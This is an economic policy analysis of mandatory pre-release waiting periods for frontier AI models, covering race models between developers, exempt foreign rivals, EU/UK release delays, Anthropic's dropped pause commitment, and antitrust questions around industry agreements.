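Staged release, which gives a small share of users the model during the wait, does little to reduce the losses from delay. If 5% of customers get early access and the screen catches half of the dangerous models, a 30-day wait must still prevent about 25% of the harm from missed models, compared with 27% if nobody gets access. The more important benefit is that real use may reveal faults the tests missed. Those faults could also harm early users and the people around them, so the first group should be no larger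 than necessary.

Guerreiro and colleagues use a formula in which the chance of learning something rises with the number of users in a trial, but each additional user adds less than the one before. Suppose a trial with one million users would certainly reveal a danger. With 10,000 users, the chance could be 10% or 63%, depending on how quickly the benefit of adding users diminishes.

A regulator could limit a new model to a small group of users and raise the limit as evidence accumulates. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) supports limits of this kind when the regulator is still learning about a technology and doesn't know what companies have learned privately. The limit should change only when the regulator's own view of the risk changes, so a developer that wanted to go from 10,000 users to a million would have to show the regulator its evidence.

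## How competing developers respond to a required wait

The comparison between a fixed wait and triggered review assumed that developers would build the same models under either rule. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that they wouldn't, but the proof contains a mistake. Qi claims that when two firms compete, a required wait makes both submit their models earlier, so the public gets worse and more harmful ones. If the proof were correct, this would be a strong objection to any fixed wait.

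### A race between two firms

In the model, two firms start developing at the same time, and each decides when to release. Quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The firm that releases first gets the larger share of the market. A firm that releases at time t earns:

e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × market share

Here r is the discount rate (later income is worth less), q(t) is the model's quality, and v(q) is what that quality is worth to customers. In Qi's example, r = 0.1, q(t) = 1 − e^(−t), v(q) = q, and the first firm gets 70% of the market.

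A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40. With a rival, each firm wants to release slightly before the other, until leading is worth no more than following. At time 0.38, both are worth about 0.215, because the leader would earn 70% of a small amount and a follower who released at 2.40 would earn 30% of a larger one. If one unit of time is a year, competition cuts the leader's development time from about 29 months to less than five.

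Qi also assumes that a model of quality q harms other people by (1 − q)², so lower-quality models do more harm. Welfare is the value to customers minus this harm, discounted over time. It is −0.587 if both firms release at 0.38, and would be highest if both waited until 2.64.

Suppose the law requires a wait, Δ, of 0.19 (about ten weeks) between submission and release, and a firm can't improve the model after submitting it. Qi claims that both firms would submit that much earlier to keep the same release date. The models would be less developed, and welfare would fall to −1.144.

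### The mistake in the proof

A firm that submits at time a now releases at a + Δ, with the quality the model had at time a. By Qi's own formula, it earns:

e^(−r(a + Δ)) × v(q(a)) × market share

The wait multiplies every payoff by the same factor, e^(−rΔ), which is about 0.98 in the example. Leading and following both become about 2% less valuable, so the firms have no reason to change when they submit, and the submission date stays at 0.38.

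A firm that submitted first at 0.19, as Qi predicts, would earn about 0.118. It could instead earn 0.211 by letting its rival go first and submitting at 2.40. In the appendix, Qi divides out the common factor and arrives at the original condition, but still states that firms submit earlier by Δ.

| | Submission | Release | Quality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.587 |
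| With the wait, according to Qi | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.17 | −1.144 |
| With the wait, recalculated | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.576 |

The last row is recalculated from the paper's formulas and does not appear in the paper. Its small improvement comes from postponing releases of this quality, which do more harm than good in the example, so the improvement is not an argument for waiting.

Even the first row is doubtful, because if both firms released at 0.38 and split the market, each would earn only 0.153, and either would do better by following at 2.40. If one firm leads and the other follows, welfare is about 0.057 without the wait and 0.056 with it. In either case, a wait that applies equally to both firms only delays everything by ten weeks.

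The model can't show that waiting is useful either, because nobody in it learns anything during the wait. It also assumes that a more developed AI system is always safer. That is reasonable for a system that makes careless mistakes, but more development can also make a system better at hacking.

### When a wait does make models worse

Firms would submit worse models if something outside the rule fixed their release date. Suppose a developer has promised a customer a new model by 1 December. With a 30-day wait, it has to finish the model by 1 November and loses a month of development. If both firms in Qi's example had to release at 0.38 regardless of the wait, the figure of −1.144 would be correct.

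A required wait can also make a firm's model more harmful when a rival is exempt. Suppose an exempt rival is certain to launch at time 1 in Qi's example. Without a wait, the other firm would release just before that, with a quality of 0.63. With a wait of 0.19, it has to submit its model at time 0.81 to launch before the rival. Quality is then only 0.55, and the harm from the model rises by nearly half.

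But if the exempt rival were going to launch before about 0.58, the firm would do better to give up first place and submit a much better model at 2.40. So an exempt rival can make a developer either hurry or fall behind, depending on how soon the rival would launch.

Qi argues that waiting periods backfire only if quality is frozen during the wait, competition is intense, and the advantage of going first comes from announcing a model rather than releasing it. But these conditions aren't enough to make a wait backfire, because even when all three hold, imposing the same wait on every developer reduces every payoff equally. Qi also accepts that a wait could be worthwhile if it helped to separate good models from bad ones.

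### Freezing a model while it waits

Qi says that a wait would improve quality if firms could keep working on their models during it, because they would release better models later. The payoff formula again implies otherwise, with no change in quality. A firm that can keep improving its model would file the papers at 0.19 and release at 0.38, the same time it would have released without the rule.

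This is a good reason to freeze the model during the wait. A freeze stops a developer from starting the waiting period with an unfinished model, and it means that testers examine the version the public will get. Qi points out that a freeze is more harmful when quality is unpredictable, because the firm can't respond to bad news. A developer that finds a serious fault should still be able to withdraw the model, repair it and file again, which would remove much of that problem.

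Freezing one model also doesn't stop development, as Qi assumes. A developer can submit version 1 on 1 March, work on version 2 throughout March, and submit that in April, when version 1 is already on sale. Each version reaches the public 30 days late, but the delays don't accumulate. After ten versions the developer is still 30 days behind where it would have been, apart from any research it loses by having less income or user feedback.

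A 30-day wait may delay release by less than 30 days if the developer was going to test the model anyway. A developer that needs 20 days for final tests can run them after filing, so the rule adds only ten days. Testing during the wait is safe if the staff running the tests keep the model isolated, but it makes the wait more likely to restart.

### Foreign and open-weight rivals

A waiting period required by US law might not cover a Chinese developer, and it would be hard to enforce against anyone who publishes model weights abroad. *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (2026) gives scores from Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. In the May figures, the best Anthropic model scored 1,503 and the best Alibaba model 1,449. By the standard formula for such scores, users would prefer the Anthropic model about 58% of the time.

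These scores measure what ordinary users like, and the gap in hacking or research ability may be much larger. But if an exempt rival is close behind, even a short wait can reverse the order of release. Suppose an American developer finishes a model on 1 March and an exempt rival finishes and releases a similar one on 11 March. With a 30-day wait, the American model comes out on 31 March, 20 days after its rival.

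The safety benefit also shrinks if attackers can get a substitute, as in Commey's model. A criminal who can download the rival's model on 11 March has no reason to wait for the American one. But if the rival is six months behind, the required wait still delays the criminal by the full 30 days.

Economists disagree about whether open models make the race worse. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, recommend public support for open models because cheap alternatives reduce the reward for being first. Qi argues that when a slower firm plans to give its model away, the leader releases sooner to make money before the free model arrives. Both effects are plausible, but neither paper measures either one.

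### Late releases in Europe and Britain

Developers can also respond to a national rule by launching elsewhere first. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is the best evidence on how often this happens. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%.

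GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets (82%) mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more trouble than text-only models.

The researchers used public sources to decide why each model was late, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator rather than admit its product wasn't ready. Meta accounts for much of the problem, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU. The other companies' combined rate must be below 11%.

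Claude 3 Opus had the longest delay of any model that was ranked highest at the time. It reached European users of Anthropic's web app 71 days after American users, though European programmers could use it through Anthropic's API from the first day. UK users never had to wait for the highest-ranked model.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delays. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period, and officials couldn't enforce them until August 2026. Delays also became less common. No publicly released model came late to either market in the first five months of 2026, though developers limited several models to selected organisations.

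These figures don't show how developers would respond to a fixed wait, because an unclear data protection rule leaves a company unsure when, or whether, it may launch, while a 30-day wait gives it a date. Most developers would probably accept a month's delay in a market as large as the EU. John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, said policymakers should take delayed access into account when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

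If a developer launches in America on 1 March and in Europe on 31 March, Europeans lose a month of use but get little protection from some of the worst dangers. Someone in America can use the model to attack a European hospital on the first day. The 30 days would still help with harms to users, such as flattery by the model, because faults might appear in America first. A required wait before the developer's first release anywhere would protect more people, but only the developer's own government could easily enforce it.

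### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's safety policy used to require the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It removed that commitment in February 2026, explaining that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

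Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited capability thresholds that had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic said that it had taken precautions anyway, but that such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act.

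Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company didn't weaken any existing safeguard and that it promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they worked better and cost about the same. That promise can raise standards, but only if a competitor adopts better safeguards first.

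This is one company's account of its own decision, and the risk of being overtaken by competitors is a convenient reason for dropping an expensive promise. Still, the change shows how hard it is to keep a commitment whose cost has no limit. On 30 November 2026 the same company adopted the 14-day wait on using new models for research, without waiting for its rivals. A company can calculate the cost of a 14-day wait, but a pause that lasts until safeguards catch up could lose it the market.

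### A wait that binds everyone

If the law applies to both developers in the March example, the first releases its model on 31 March and the second on 10 April, so the first keeps its ten-day lead. It can spend the 30 days on tests without falling behind, because it couldn't have released the model sooner. The wait removes the disadvantage of testing only for those 30 days, so a developer that wants to test for 40 days still loses ten days.

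Choi and colleagues model this problem with two firms and two periods. Each firm can release its model in the first period or spend that period testing. In the simplest version, the market for safe models is worth 1 per period, and unsafe models cost their developers 1 in liability. The table applies their formulas to a case in which tests always reveal danger, the two models are either both safe or both unsafe, and a firm that releases first keeps 90% of the later market.

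| Chance that the models are unsafe | Each firm's profit if both wait | Each firm's profit if both release now | Profit from releasing alone | Profit from waiting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 52% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

At 60%, a firm that expects its rival to wait should wait too. But if it expects the rival to release, it should also release, even though both then earn half what they would if both waited. Firms can therefore end up racing only because each fears the other will release, and a believable promise to wait from each firm could stop this.

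A promise to wait isn't enough at 52%, because each firm earns more by releasing early, no matter what the other does. Yet both firms would be slightly better off if a law made them wait, even without counting the harm to the public. This is the best economic argument for a wait that binds every developer.

The case for a required wait depends on the tests being good. If they are poor, Choi and colleagues find that firms may wait too long to release, because each hopes to learn from the other's release. A required wait would then delay the most useful evidence, which comes from releases. They recommend regulation based on risk assessment, such as the EU's AI Act, rather than a fixed wait.

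### Small developers

Even a wait that applies to every developer burdens some more than others. A large company can keep selling its previous model during a 30-day wait. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell needs another $20 million to survive it. The delay also reduces the present value of the new model's income by about 0.8% for a company that can borrow at 10% a year, and by about 3.2% for one that has to borrow at 40%.

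A required wait might lead some small developers to leave the market. In Qi's model, a firm that develops much more slowly than its rival leaves if following that rival pays less than its other options, and extra costs would make this more likely. Qi also finds that having fewer competitors reduces the pressure to release early, so losing a developer could slow the race. But customers would have less choice and probably pay higher prices, and the remaining firms would have more power.

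Lawmakers could exempt small companies, but a small company with a frontier model could then release it ahead of rivals that had to wait. Exempting weaker models, whoever makes them, would be better. Public money for outside testing would also help small developers, though it wouldn't replace the income they lose during the wait.

### Agreements between companies

Developers could in theory agree on a wait without a law. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that would stop developing a dangerous technology if their rivals stopped too. If each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, and both are rational and know it, the race always ends at a limited level of technology. If the news arrives slowly enough, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops loses ground long before its rival responds, and distrust has a similar effect.

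The analysis models a permanent stop, not a 30-day wait, but the point about monitoring applies to both. An agreement on internal use would be harder to keep than one on release, because outsiders can see when a developer releases a model early but can't easily see when it starts using one for its own research.

American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is another obstacle. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which made paid subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that the heads of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly supported Amodei's September essay on the day he published it.

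The plaintiffs' claims are only allegations, and public support for an idea is not obviously an agreement to carry it out. An actual agreement among the four developers to hold every model for 30 days would fit the plaintiffs' theory much better. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start working on safety.

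*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down by itself. Anthropic did this two months after the suit with its 14-day wait. Fortune adds that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A wait imposed by Congress would therefore avoid their main complaint, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with each other. It would also bind a developer that refused to join any agreement. However, President Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation.
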